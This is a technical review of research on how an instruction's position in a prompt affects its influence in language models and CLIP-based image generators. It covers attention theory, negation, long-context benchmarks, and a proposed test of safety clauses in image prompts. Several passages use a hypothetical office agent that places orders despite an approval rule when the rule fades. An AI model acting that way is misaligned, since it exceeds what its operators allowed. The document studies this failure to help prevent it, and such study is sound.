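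Five of the ten models use ALiBi, a positional encoding that lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between two tokens. For these models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the text's content from the attention calculation, and the predictions still came close. This suggests much of the average profile does not depend on what the words mean. They also made the attention output 20% weaker or stronger in six models. The theory predicted the direction of the change at the start and end of the prompt in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

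Chowdhury and Herasimchyk and colleagues also criticise each other's approach. Chowdhury objects that mixing values from trained models can't show what the architecture does by itself. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that constant mixing gives a spike on one token instead of the broad rise seen in real models, and that it moves all influence to the first token in a deep enough network. Both objections are fair, since Chowdhury has better evidence about where the U-shape comes from, while Herasimchyk and colleagues better describe the models people use.

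#### Why the U-shape is not a law

Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample with three tokens. It obeys the causal mask and satisfies their general condition, but the second and third tokens put 98 to 99% of their attention on the second. After moderate mixing, the first, second and third tokens have 2%, 84% and 14% of the influence. A model that had learned to look for rules could similarly focus its attention on a rule in the middle of a prompt.

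*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by tracing sensitivity from the output back to the input. An early token has more routes to the output, but this doesn't guarantee it more influence, because the contributions along these routes are vectors and can cancel out.

In Huan and Yuan's analysis, the residual connection preserves an advantage for recent tokens only if the output already depends mainly on the end of the input. This condition holds when a model generates an answer, because it predicts the next token from the last position, but not for a training objective that counts errors at every position equally. They therefore prove a U-shape only under extra conditions on the size of the contributions to the output and how far they cancel.

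They also tried to remove the U-shape in a simulation with 48 tokens. Initially, average influence was 3.23 in the first fifth of the input, 0.14 in the middle and 1.35 in the last fifth, where 1 would be an even share. Giving neglected positions more weight in the training objective raised the middle's average only to 0.16. Another method made the three regions almost equal, but it used a separate control for every position, which a real model lacks.

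Together, the papers support the U-shape as a common tendency of trained models, so a developer who must place a rule without testing has reason to prefer the start or end of the prompt.

### How a prompt fades as text follows it

An instruction at the start of a prompt is still diluted as the prompt gets longer. In the example with two layers of even attention, the first of n tokens has a weight of (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) / n. With 1,000 tokens, this is 0.75%, about 11 times the weight of the middle token. With 100,000 tokens, it falls to 0.012%, even though the first token's lead over the middle token grows to about 17 times.

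Xiang studied this fading by giving a model two different prompts, each followed by the same text, and comparing the model's internal vectors. Any difference that remains in the shared text must come from the prompts. The paper takes its name from the idea in physics that black holes have "no hair", meaning that they keep almost no trace of what fell into them.

The theorem states that after t tokens of shared text, the difference in a model with L layers is at most

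C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model but not on t. Division by t expresses dilution. The logarithm allows for relay, in which later tokens that have absorbed part of the prompt pass it on.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The attention scores must have a fixed upper limit. Most current designs meet this condition, but designs whose scores grow with the length of the input do not.
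- Each token must be able to attend to all earlier tokens, which excludes models that look back only over a fixed window.
- The vectors must stay away from zero at the points where the model rescales them to a standard size. Xiang checked this on samples but did not prove it for all texts.

Even when a model meets the theorem's conditions, the theorem is informative only when t is much larger than P × e^Δ. For Pythia-160m with a 50-token prompt, that means more than a billion tokens, so the theorem reveals little about inputs of practical length. Xiang's measurements provide evidence at practical lengths, covering up to about 2,000 tokens and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In trained models, beyond the first layers, a tenfold increase in text reduced the difference between two prompts to roughly 20 to 28% of its earlier size. In untrained models it fell to 32 to 63%, so training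 made the difference fade faster.

This is less serious for safety instructions than it sounds. The text after each prompt was an unrelated Wikipedia passage, so remembering the prompt did not help the model predict the next word. When the office manager's agent is about to place an order, the approval rule becomes relevant and learned attention may find it again, but the measurements did not include such a case.

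The theorem is called conditional because it compares models given the same text. In normal use, the prompt also shapes the text, which can then carry the prompt's effect forward. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text after 512 tokens, with 81 to 84% accuracy. It could no longer detect differences in detail, phrasing or genre.

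A prohibition is harder to carry forward in this way. Obeying "answer in French" leaves French text behind as a reminder, but obeying "do not place an order" may leave nothing. This could help explain why a required incident number persisted in Gamage's sessions while a prohibition faded, although neither author tested the explanation.

### Tests of extra attention to the system prompt

If dilution causes the fading, extra attention to the prompt should slow it. Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the input's length. At full strength, this increase exactly cancels dilution when attention is otherwise spread evenly. At half strength, it multiplies the prompt's weight by 10 when the input is 100 times as long as the prompt.

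In the trained Pythia-160m, the full bonus cut the rate of fading in the last layer by more than half, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. The half-strength bonus slowed the fading by about a quarter and raised perplexity by only 2.6%. As a control, Xiang gave the half-strength bonus to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The fading hardly changed, so the extra attention must go to the prompt's own tokens to slow it.

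Xiang then tested whether the bonus improves obedience, using the system prompt "answer only in French" and two small Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Without extra attention | With extra attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5-billion-parameter model, one long answer: entirely in French | 31% | 94% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, one long answer: entirely in French | 84% | 94–100% |
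| 1.5-billion-parameter model, eight-turn conversation: entirely in French | 78% | 84–91% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, one long answer: second half talks about the instruction | 19% | 56–69% |

The gain in the smaller model is large. The gain in conversations is weak evidence because there were only 32 per condition, and even the best result was four more entirely in French. Replies in the conversations also became about 10% shorter.

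The main side effect, shown in the last row, is that the model starts to write about its instruction. This is partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. The conversations did not have this problem in their later turns.

A constant bonus of the same average size worked about as well as one that grew with length. Extra attention therefore helps, but the result does not show that growing dilution caused the models to drift into English. The test is also easy, because French text itself prompts the model to continue in French. A ban on placing orders would be a harder and more useful test.

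### What carries over to CLIP

CLIP's text encoder also has a causal mask, so each of its vectors reflects only the words up to that point. In "a crowded market at dusk, no weapons", the vector for "market" is the same whether or not "no weapons" follows. In a full prompt of 77 positions, the first word can affect 76 vectors, while the last word can affect only its own and the end marker's. When software splits a long prompt into chunks, the same pattern applies within each chunk.

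The last position may not have the same advantage in image generation. A language model predicts its next token from the last vector, but Stable Diffusion's image model receives all 77 vectors. If the image model gave equal weight to all the vectors in the four-token example with residual connections, the words would have 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the influence, from first to last. The last word, which has the most influence on the last vector, would have the least influence overall. Real image models don't weight the vectors equally, so this example is a reason to expect a bias towards early words, but it can't be used to estimate the size of that bias. Experiments on CLIP have measured such a bias directly.

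Chowdhury also found the U-shape in GPT-2, which, like CLIP, has a causal mask and a separate encoding for each position. A similar profile is therefore plausible at CLIP's end marker, but none of the four papers tested CLIP. The no-hair theorem has little bearing on CLIP because it concerns very long texts. The market prompt's 11-token safety clause would fill a seventh of CLIP's input, so dilution would be a minor problem if the clause survived truncation.

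T5's encoder has no causal mask, so a clause at the end of a prompt can affect the vectors of all the words before it. The language models that generators such as FLUX.2 use as text encoders normally have this mask.

### Why influence does not predict disobedience

These theories describe how much a token affects the output, but not in which direction. A change that makes a forbidden order more likely counts the same as one that makes it less likely. Chowdhury explicitly does not equate this sensitivity with the ability to retrieve information, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between the two to future work. Experiments have found that models retrieve facts more accurately from the beginning and end of a long input than from the middle, but obeying a rule requires more than retrieving it.

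The effect of weakening a rule also depends on the rest of the prompt. Suppose the office manager's agent chooses between placing an order and asking for approval, and converts the difference between their scores into a probability the way attention does. The approval rule adds 3 to the score for asking, and the rest of the prompt adds 1 to the score for ordering. The agent then orders in 12% of cases. If the rule adds only 1.5, the agent orders in 38%.

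Now suppose the rest of the prompt favours asking by 4, perhaps because the manager has only requested a comparison of suppliers. Even if the rule has no influence, the agent orders in only 2% of cases. The same loss of influence can therefore cause many violations in one task and almost none in another.

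## Experiments on text encoders and image generation

Suppose the book publisher shortens the description of the medieval market to 60 tokens. The safety clause, "with no weapons, no blood and no injured people", now takes up tokens 61 to 71, so all of it fits within CLIP's limit. It may still have little effect on the picture, because CLIP uses late text less than early text and handles the word "no" badly in any position.

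### The 20-token estimate

CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder. Each turns its input into one vector, and training brings the vectors of an image and its caption close together. Researchers can therefore test the text encoder by retrieval. They encode a caption, rank a set of images by how similar their vectors are to the caption's, and count how often the right image comes first.

In *Long-CLIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used retrieval to estimate CLIP's effective input length. They collected 200 similar images of city scenes, generated a long caption for each with GPT-4V, and gave CLIP longer and longer portions of the captions. Accuracy rose only slowly once the input passed 20 tokens. They concluded that CLIP effectively uses at most about 20 tokens, a quarter of what it accepts.

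They attribute this to CLIP learning mostly from short captions, which gave the encodings of later positions little training. COCO, a standard collection of short captions, averages 13.5 tokens per caption.

Slowing gains are imperfect evidence of an effective length, because long captions usually open with a summary of the whole image. The text after token 20 may therefore carry less information, in which case even a perfect encoder would gain less from it. Zhang and colleagues' retrained encoder kept improving up to the longest captions, so the later text did contain something useful, but this doesn't show how much of CLIP's slowdown was due to position.

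The figure of 20 is also too low if taken literally, because CLIP uses some text beyond token 20. It is better understood as the point where extra text starts to help less. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) gave the original CLIP either the first sentence of a caption or the first two. On DOCCI, a collection of images with detailed human-written captions, the first sentence takes up about 25 tokens, and leaving out the second lowered the accuracy of finding the right caption for an image by 9.5 percentage points. On Urban1k, a set of 1,000 city scenes, accuracy fell by 21.5 points.

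### Moving text without changing it

In *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, Wu and Albreiki (2025) divided each Urban1k caption into six segments to separate the effect of position from that of content. They kept one segment, replaced the other five with padding (meaningless tokens that normally fill unused places), and tried the remaining segment in all six positions. The words and the image stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the position.

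The first experiment used Long-CLIP, an encoder that Zhang and colleagues had retrained for longer text. It found the right image in 58.1% of cases when the first segment of the original caption was placed at the start, but in only 27.8% when that segment was placed at the end. Every segment worked best at the start, including those from the end of the original caption. Content also mattered, because the first segment gave the best results at every position.

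Padding in front of the text is an unusual input and could exaggerate the effect, but Wu and Albreiki found a similar pattern when they filled the other positions with dummy Latin text. Lavoie and colleagues used ordinary English, putting one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of two-sentence captions. This pushed the informative words back by up to about 25 tokens, and accuracy fell for all four encoders they tested.

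The original CLIP, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, was among the less sensitive of these encoders. When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first two sentences of the Urban1k captions, its accuracy changed by about one point at most. Wu and Albreiki also found a weaker bias when they moved parts of short captions through CLIP's 77 positions. The steep fall from 58.1% to 27.8% occurred in an encoder with a 248-token window, so it does not show that a clause at token 61 has half the influence of one at the start.

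### Causes of the early advantage

The causal mask favours early words in theory, but it can't fully explain the sensitivity to position. SigLIP, a Google model related to CLIP, has no causal mask in its text encoder, yet it was more sensitive to position than CLIP. Swapping two sentences lowered the score of its successor, SigLIP2, by 8.5 points on DOCCI.

Long-CLIP's sensitivity to position comes partly from training on captions that open with a summary. When Wu and Albreiki retrained the model on captions with their sentences in random order, moving the first segment to the end reduced accuracy from 58.1% to 38.2%. This drop of 19.9 points is about a third smaller than the 30.3-point drop without shuffling. The rest of the effect may come from CLIP's original training, which happened before the shuffling.

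The effect of position encoding is harder to judge. TULIP is an encoder that replaces CLIP's fixed position encodings with relative ones. In Wu and Albreiki's test, moving the first segment by two places cut TULIP's accuracy from 66% to 6.5%, while Long-CLIP's fell only from 58.2% to 48.5%. Wu and Albreiki conclude that fixed encodings reduce the bias.

The results of Lavoie and colleagues make this doubtful. When they swapped the first and fourth sentences of complete captions, TULIP lost 7.3 points, slightly less than a Long-CLIP model of the same size. TULIP's collapse in the other test may therefore be mostly due to long runs of padding before the text, which image prompts would not normally contain. In both studies, relative encodings did not remove the bias.

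### Stretching the position embeddings

Zhang and colleagues' method is now the standard way to extend CLIP's input length. They keep the encodings of the first 20 positions, which are well trained, and stretch the other 57 by a factor of four. *FineLIP* (2025), a later encoder built the same way, gives the resulting length as 20 + (77 − 20) × 4 = 248 tokens.

For a new position p beyond 20, the stretching works in two steps:

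q = 20 + (p − 20) / 4

E_new(p) = (1 − α) × E_old(q rounded down) + α × E_old(q rounded up)

Here E_old and E_new are the old and new position encodings, and α is the fractional part of q. For example, new position 30 gives q = 22.5, so its encoding is the average of old encodings 22 and 23. The formula printed in the *Long-CLIP* paper divides the whole position by the stretching factor, which would map position 21 to about 5. For the method to work as the text describes, only the part of the position beyond 20 should be divided.

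Stretching makes room for more tokens but does not by itself increase the effective length. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the stretched encoder on about a million images with long captions. They matched each image to its long caption, and a simplified version of the image's vector to a short summary. A cruder method, which stretched all positions equally and trained only on long captions, reduced accuracy on short COCO captions by 14.4%.

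Training on the summaries helped Long-CLIP with short text but also made it rely on the opening sentence. Lavoie and colleagues found that moving this sentence to fourth place lowered Long-CLIP's score on DOCCI by 9.7 points, while deleting it lowered the score by 17.1. Moving the sentence caused more than half as large a drop as deleting it, even though all the words were still there.

Their own encoder, DeBias-CLIP, has the same design as Long-CLIP but is trained differently. They replaced the summaries with sentences picked at random from each caption, excluding the first, and added padding in front to train later positions more. The table gives their results on DOCCI for the larger version of each encoder.

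| Encoder | Main change | Loss when first and fourth sentences swap places | Loss when the first sentence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | Stretched position encodings | 8.7 points | 18.3 points |
| TULIP | Relative position encodings | 7.3 points | 16.1 points |
| SmartCLIP | Matches each text to selected image features | 6.9 points | 15.9 points |
| DeBias-CLIP | Training without the opening summary | 2.0 points | 12.1 points |

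DeBias-CLIP still loses a lot when the first sentence is missing, as any encoder should, because the information is gone. The much smaller loss from swapping suggests that better training data can remove most of the position effect. SigLIP and SigLIP2 still lost 6.1 and 6.5 points after the same training, so how well the training works depends on the encoder.

*β-CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), another successor, keeps the stretched encodings and matches individual sentences and phrases to the relevant parts of the image. It finds the right image for 91.8% of the Urban1k captions, compared with about 80% for the smaller version of Long-CLIP.

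In *HyFL-CLIP*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested damaged captions. When they deleted about half the words at random, their encoder still found the right image in 70.2% of cases, against 48.9% for Long-CLIP. They also found that order mattered less than content, since Long-CLIP scored 61.8% with the sentences shuffled and 55.4% without the first sentence.

The deletion test is less reassuring for safety clauses than for captions. An encoder can match a long caption to the right image with half the words missing because the caption contains overlapping clues. A prohibition usually lacks this redundancy, so if "no" doesn't affect the encoding, the rest of the prompt can't make up for it.

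### Late details in the picture

Retrieval compares images with one vector for the whole text, while Stable Diffusion's image model receives a vector for every token position. A weakness measured in retrieval may therefore be larger or smaller in image generation.

Kim (2024), in *Long prompt Text to Image Analysis with Davidsonian Scene Graph Framework*, measured how a detail's position in the prompt affects whether it appears in the image. Kim gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the DOCCI descriptions, which average about 150 tokens, and used a second model to answer questions about the resulting images. Each question concerned one detail, so Kim could plot the score against that detail's position. The score dropped sharply after position 30. Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced the same pattern.

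The drop starts well before the 77-token cut, so truncation does not explain it. But Kim left the details where the writers had put them, so the drop may reflect object size rather than position. People tend to describe large objects before small ones, and small objects are harder to draw.

Kim also tested ways to handle long prompts. The upper bound on the score was 0.72. The standard encoder scored 0.45 and Long-CLIP scored 0.48, while ELLA, which replaces CLIP with T5 and trains a new connection to the image model, scored 0.66. Splitting the prompt into chunks of 77 tokens gave 0.50, but chunks of 30 tokens gave only 0.43. With chunking, the score also dipped every 77 tokens. This suggests that each chunk has its own weak positions, so a clause could lose influence at the end of any chunk.

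A test with three objects comes closer to isolating the effect of order. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024), a study of mix-ups between objects, reports results for six such prompts in an appendix. The first object always appeared more than 20% of the time, while the second and third appeared less than 20% and 10% of the time, respectively. Order of mention can also influence where things appear, which *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tests by naming the same two figures in reverse order.

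Repairing the text encoder improves image generation less than it improves retrieval. Lavoie and colleagues put Long-CLIP and DeBias-CLIP into SDXL and generated images from 1,000 long captions. The generated images' similarity to the originals was 0.515 with Long-CLIP and 0.528 with DeBias-CLIP. They did not repeat the sentence swap with generated images, so it is unclear whether DeBias-CLIP makes image generation less sensitive to sentence order.

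### Long-prompt benchmarks

Newer generators accept far longer prompts, and benchmarks now test how much of a long prompt appears in the picture. *DetailMaster* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 generators on 4,116 prompts averaging 285 tokens. The prompts began as detailed captions of real images, and AI models added further attributes, locations and relationships. A scoring system then checked the generated pictures for each of these details. The table shows the percentage that each of five generators got right.

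| Generator | Attributes of objects | Locations | Relationships | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.8 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 64.5 |
| SDXL | 24.4 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 68.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 51.5 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 51.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT Image-1 | 59.4 | 53.9 | 63.1 | 98.9 |

The newer generators are much better, but even GPT Image-1, which has since had successors, got about two in five object attributes wrong. Jiao and colleagues also tested Nano Banana 2, a 2026 model from Google, and found that attributes still leaked from one object to another.

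The lighting scores show why a safety test needs a baseline. Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally receives only about a quarter of an average prompt in this benchmark, yet it got the lighting right in 64.5% of cases. Many of these pictures may have the lighting the model would have produced anyway. Similarly, a market scene without weapons is evidence that the safety clause worked only if the generator often adds weapons when the clause is missing.

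Jiao and colleagues analysed the effect of prompt length in ten image generators, and accuracy fell in all ten as prompts got longer. More figures were missing, and those that did appear had more wrong attributes. The longer prompts also contained more requirements, which compete with one another, so the benchmark measures the combined effect of length and number of requirements. It does not test position.

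In a separate experiment, Jiao and colleagues tested whether the token limit or the length of the training prompts matters more. They trained four versions of a modified SDXL, with a limit of 77 or 512 tokens and with short or long training prompts. The version with the low limit and short prompts got relationships right in 8.4% of cases. Raising only the limit gave 10.1%, lengthening only the training prompts gave 10.7%, and doing both gave 13.1%. They conclude that long training prompts matter more than a high limit. This holds for attributes, locations and relationships, but the higher limit helped more with background and style.

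Training length also matters for LongAlign, a method that encodes a long prompt sentence by sentence. *Long-Text-to-Image Generation via Compositional Prompt Decomposition* (2026) reports that LongAlign does well on DetailMaster prompts of up to 300 tokens, the length of most of its training prompts, but that its performance drops by up to 30% on prompts of more than 500 tokens. When the study extended a simple prompt step by step, a house and a yard gradually disappeared from LongAlign's pictures. Added detail can therefore make a model omit something the user asked for in the original prompt. The study's own method, PRISM, which splits the prompt into parts, kept both the house and the yard.

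DetailMaster scores only things that should appear in an image, so an image could meet every requirement and still contain a sword that the prompt prohibited.

### Padding and template tokens

Most prompts are shorter than the encoder's window, and software fills the remaining positions with padding. Removing a phrase's own vectors may not remove its influence, because some generators store information in the padding.

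*Padding Tone* (2025) tested whether padding carries information about the prompt in six image generators, using 500 prompts and ten images per prompt. The experimenters encoded each prompt together with its padding, then replaced either the prompt's vectors or the padding's vectors with ones from an input that contained only padding. If an image still resembled the prompt without the prompt's own vectors, the padding must have carried the information.

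Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL did not use the padding. LDM and LLaMA-UNet, whose text encoders were also trained during image training, stored the prompt's meaning in it. In LLaMA-UNet, the padding closest to the prompt held the most. Images generated from the first fifth of the padding scored 0.30 for similarity to the prompt, compared with 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third.

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 behave differently because their image models update the text vectors during generation. Their padding starts with almost no meaning and gains some as the image forms. Replacing FLUX's prompt vectors before every attention step, so that only the padding remained, produced images with a similarity of 0.72 to the originals, compared with 0.46 for clean padding alone. The padding seemed to hold visual qualities, such as the cosiness of a room, more than the exact content of the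 prompt.

Some image generators that use a language model as their text encoder wrap the prompt in a chat template, a fixed set of tokens that marks where a message begins and ends. According to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), most image-to-text attention goes to these template tokens. The prompt's meaning passes to the image in the first layer, and the identity of objects then passes from the image to the template tokens. Deeper layers rely mainly on the template tokens.

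Attention is therefore a poor measure of whether a safety clause works in such generators, because the clause could receive little attention after the first layer and still affect the picture through the template tokens. To find out whether the clause works, a researcher has to change it and see how the pictures change.

### Negation

A prohibition can fail even at the start of a prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe CLIP as treating a text like a bag of concepts, largely ignoring how they relate. Given a picture of a lemon and an aubergine, CLIP may match it to "a purple lemon" with high confidence. If it handles "no weapons" in the same way, the resulting description of the picture will include weapons.

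In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested how well these models handle negation, using NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In one task, a model must find images that contain one thing but not another. In the other, it must choose the correct caption from several, some of which say that something is absent. The models often did no better than chance.

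Training data is a likely cause of CLIP's difficulty with negation, since people who caption a photograph rarely list what isn't in it. When Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on millions of captions with negations, its accuracy on the multiple-choice task rose by 28% and its recall on searches with negation rose by 10%. The improvement shows that CLIP's design does not prevent it from learning negation, but existing Stable Diffusion models use encoders without this training.

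NegBench tests only encoders, but GenAI-Bench tests image generators, using 1,600 prompts labelled by the skills they require. Negation is one of the ten skills. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses GenAI-Bench to compare language models as text encoders. An average over all ten skills can hide a failure at negation, so a service that relies on prohibitions should check the negation score separately.

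Negation also complicates the advice to put safety text first. If the encoder represents "weapons" but not "no", an early position strengthens the effect of the wrong word. The publisher's clause might then do less harm at token 61 than at token 1. Describing the wanted scene, for example "unarmed villagers at a peaceful market", avoids the word "weapons", although "unarmed" is also a kind of negation.

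### When a negative prompt takes effect

A negative prompt avoids the problem with "no", but Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* that it takes effect only after the main prompt has begun to produce the unwanted content. It then removes the content by cancelling it out.

The guidance formula shows why a negative prompt's ability to cancel an object depends on timing. Suppose the main prompt adds 0.10 of "sword" in a guard's hand. If the negative prompt also predicts 0.10 there, the weights of 7.5 and 6.5 from the earlier example give 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10, so the sword is weak.

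Early in the process, however, the picture is mostly noise, and the two predictions may put the sword in different places. If the negative prompt's prediction has nothing in the guard's hand, the full 0.75 remains there, and the subtraction happens somewhere else, where there was no sword.

By the time the two prompts' predictions agree, the main prompt may have settled the composition. Removing the sword can then leave the guard with a raised, empty fist. Moving "weapons" to the front of the negative prompt might strengthen that word's vectors, but the negative prompt still wouldn't start cancelling the sword until it had begun to appear in the image.

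### Moving a safety term through an image prompt

None of these experiments varied the position of a safety term in an image prompt and counted the unsafe images that resulted. The retrieval studies varied the position of text but didn't generate images, the long-prompt benchmarks generated images without moving the text, and NegBench tests negation without varying position or generating images. Their results can't simply be added together, because a late position and poor handling of negation may have opposite effects on the number of unsafe images.

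The missing experiment would take little compute to run on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It needs scenes in which weapons often appear without any instruction, such as guards at a castle gate. Real prompts would be best, and *LongT2IBench* (2025) shows one source, the public collection DiffusionDB. Each prompt should be a list of short phrases totaling about 60 tokens, so that "no weapons" can go between any two of them without exceeding the token limit.

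The researcher would place the term near tokens 1, 15, 30, 45 and 60, and use the same random starting noise for every version. Four comparisons are necessary:

- The prompt without the term gives the baseline.
- The word "weapons" alone, in the same positions, shows whether "no" has any effect.
- A harmless phrase of the same length shows whether shifting the other words changes the picture.
- An empty main-prompt slot, with "weapons" at different positions in a long negative prompt, tests position without negation.

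Any built-in safety mechanism, such as Safe Latent Diffusion, should be off during the test. The person or model checking the images for weapons should not see the prompt. *Everything in Its Place* (2026), a benchmark for spatial relations, hides the prompt from its grading model and lets that model decline to answer instead of guessing.

The researcher would need about 290 independent pictures per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe pictures from 20% to 30%. Comparing the rates across positions would then help identify the cause.

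| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Weapons are rarest when "no weapons" comes first and become more common as it moves back | The prohibition works but loses influence with position |
| Weapons are as common as in the baseline at every position | The term has no measurable effect |
| Weapons are most common when "no weapons" comes first | The encoder registers "weapons" but not "no" |

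Running the same test on FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image would show whether using a language model as the text encoder solves the problem. Those generators accept much longer prompts, so the researcher could also place the term several hundred tokens into the prompt.

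## Experiments on finding facts in long inputs

Researchers have often put the same piece of text at different positions in a long language-model input while keeping everything else the same. The text was usually a fact rather than a rule, and the model had to answer a question about it.

### Lost in the Middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments in *Lost in the Middle* (2023; journal version 2024). They gave a model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were the closest matches a search system could find that did not contain it. The researchers then varied the position of the passage with the answer.

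The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, about 3,000 tokens in all. For comparison, it also gives the percentages with only the passage containing the answer and with no passages, where the model had to rely on its training.

| Model | Only the right passage | Answer in 1st of 20 | Answer in 10th | Answer in 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 88.3 | 75.8 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
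| Claude-1.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 81.9 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 31.5 |
| LongChat-13B | 83.4 | 68.6 | 55.3 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages. The prompt included an instruction to use only the supplied passages, so the model probably took some answers from a wrong passage when it would have answered correctly from memory. The other three models always did better with passages than without.

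Even in 2023, models varied a lot in how much accuracy they lost from extra text in general and how much they lost from having the answer in the middle. Adding nineteen other passages lowered MPT's accuracy by at least 25.6 points wherever the answer stood, while moving the answer changed it by at most 4.5 points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the extra passages lowered accuracy by at least 12.5 points, and a bad position lowered it by up to 22 more.

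Liu and colleagues ruled out the explanation that models had learned to favour the first results because search results usually come in order of relevance. The middle remained weakest when they shuffled the other passages and told the model that the order was random. A larger context window did not help, since the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored almost the same as the 4,000-token version on inputs that fit in both. Model size did matter in the Llama 2 family, where the smallest model favoured only the end of the input and the two larger ones favoured both ends.

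A second task used random identifiers instead of natural language. The model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of identifiers and had to return the one paired with a given key. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, but with 300 pairs, about 15,000 tokens, the accuracy of the larger-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the matching pair was in the worst position. When Liu and colleagues put the key before the list as well as after it, the same model got every answer right. This may have helped because the causal mask lets the model use the key while processing the list only if the key comes first. The same change hardly affected the results with Wikipedia passages.

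Training can also reduce the loss in the middle. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes this loss to training data that doesn't teach models that important information can appear anywhere in the input. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens within inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This largely removed the loss, much as better captions removed most of the position effect in DeBias-CLIP.

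### Tests with fewer cues

In the simplest retrieval test, called needle in a haystack, the experimenter hides one sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks the model about it. By 2024 many models were nearly perfect at this, partly because the question usually repeats the needle's words and attention is good at matching repeated words.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 13 tasks, some of which require the model to find more than one match. In a tracing task, the input might state that X1 is 12345, much later that X2 equals X1, and later still that X3 equals X2. The model must list every variable whose value is 12345. In an aggregation task, it must find the most common words in a long list. GPT-4's average score fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 96.7% to 94.4%.

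Hsieh and colleagues also examined the errors of one open model, Yi-34B. In long question-answering inputs, its accuracy approached its accuracy with no documents, and some of its answers matched those it gave without them. A model that treated a safety instruction this way would fall back on its default behaviour, which may look sensible to a user who has forgotten the instruction.

RULER's questions still share many words with the text that contains the answers. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. One of its needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden, because the question and the needle share no useful words. The study tested 12 models, with each needle placed at 26 evenly spaced points. GPT-4o's score fell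 from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and ten of the 12 models fell below half their short-input scores.

On their separate tests, Hsieh and colleagues put the effective length of Llama 3.1 70B at 64,000 tokens, and Modarressi and colleagues put it at 2,000. Their pass marks differ somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain a factor of 32, so effective length depends heavily on the task. A single effective length is therefore of little use to a developer deciding how long a prompt can safely be.

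Chroma's technical report *Context Rot* (July 2025) objects that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs need outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests two abilities at once. This is true, but a model without that knowledge would also fail on short inputs, and Modarressi and colleagues compare each model's long-input scores with its own short-input score.

Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, with varying similarity to the question. It kept each question and needle fixed and lengthened only the irrelevant text. Across 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. Even one distractor, a sentence on the same subject that did not answer the question, lowered accuracy. Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it makes a search database that helps developers keep inputs short,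 but it published the code so others could check the work.

Short inputs can also be difficult when a model must combine many facts. *NeedleChain* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on questions of this kind. All five were nearly perfect at ordinary retrieval, but their accuracy began to drop when they had to combine more than ten facts. With 50 facts, it was no longer high, even though the input was only about 500 tokens long. A model may therefore struggle to apply a company policy with fifty interacting clauses, including one that fits on two pages.

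### Scores in 2026

Developers now often report results on a test called MRCR. The model receives a long conversation containing several similar requests, such as eight requests for a poem about rain, and must reproduce the answer to one specified request. The other seven poems are strong distractors.

In March 2026, most models still performed poorly on inputs near a million tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released in September, shows how quickly this changed. The table compares results on shorter and longer inputs for that model and four others from 2026.

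| Model | Test | Shorter inputs | Longest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR, OpenAI version | 91.5% at 256,000–512,000 tokens | 73.8% at 512,000–1 million |
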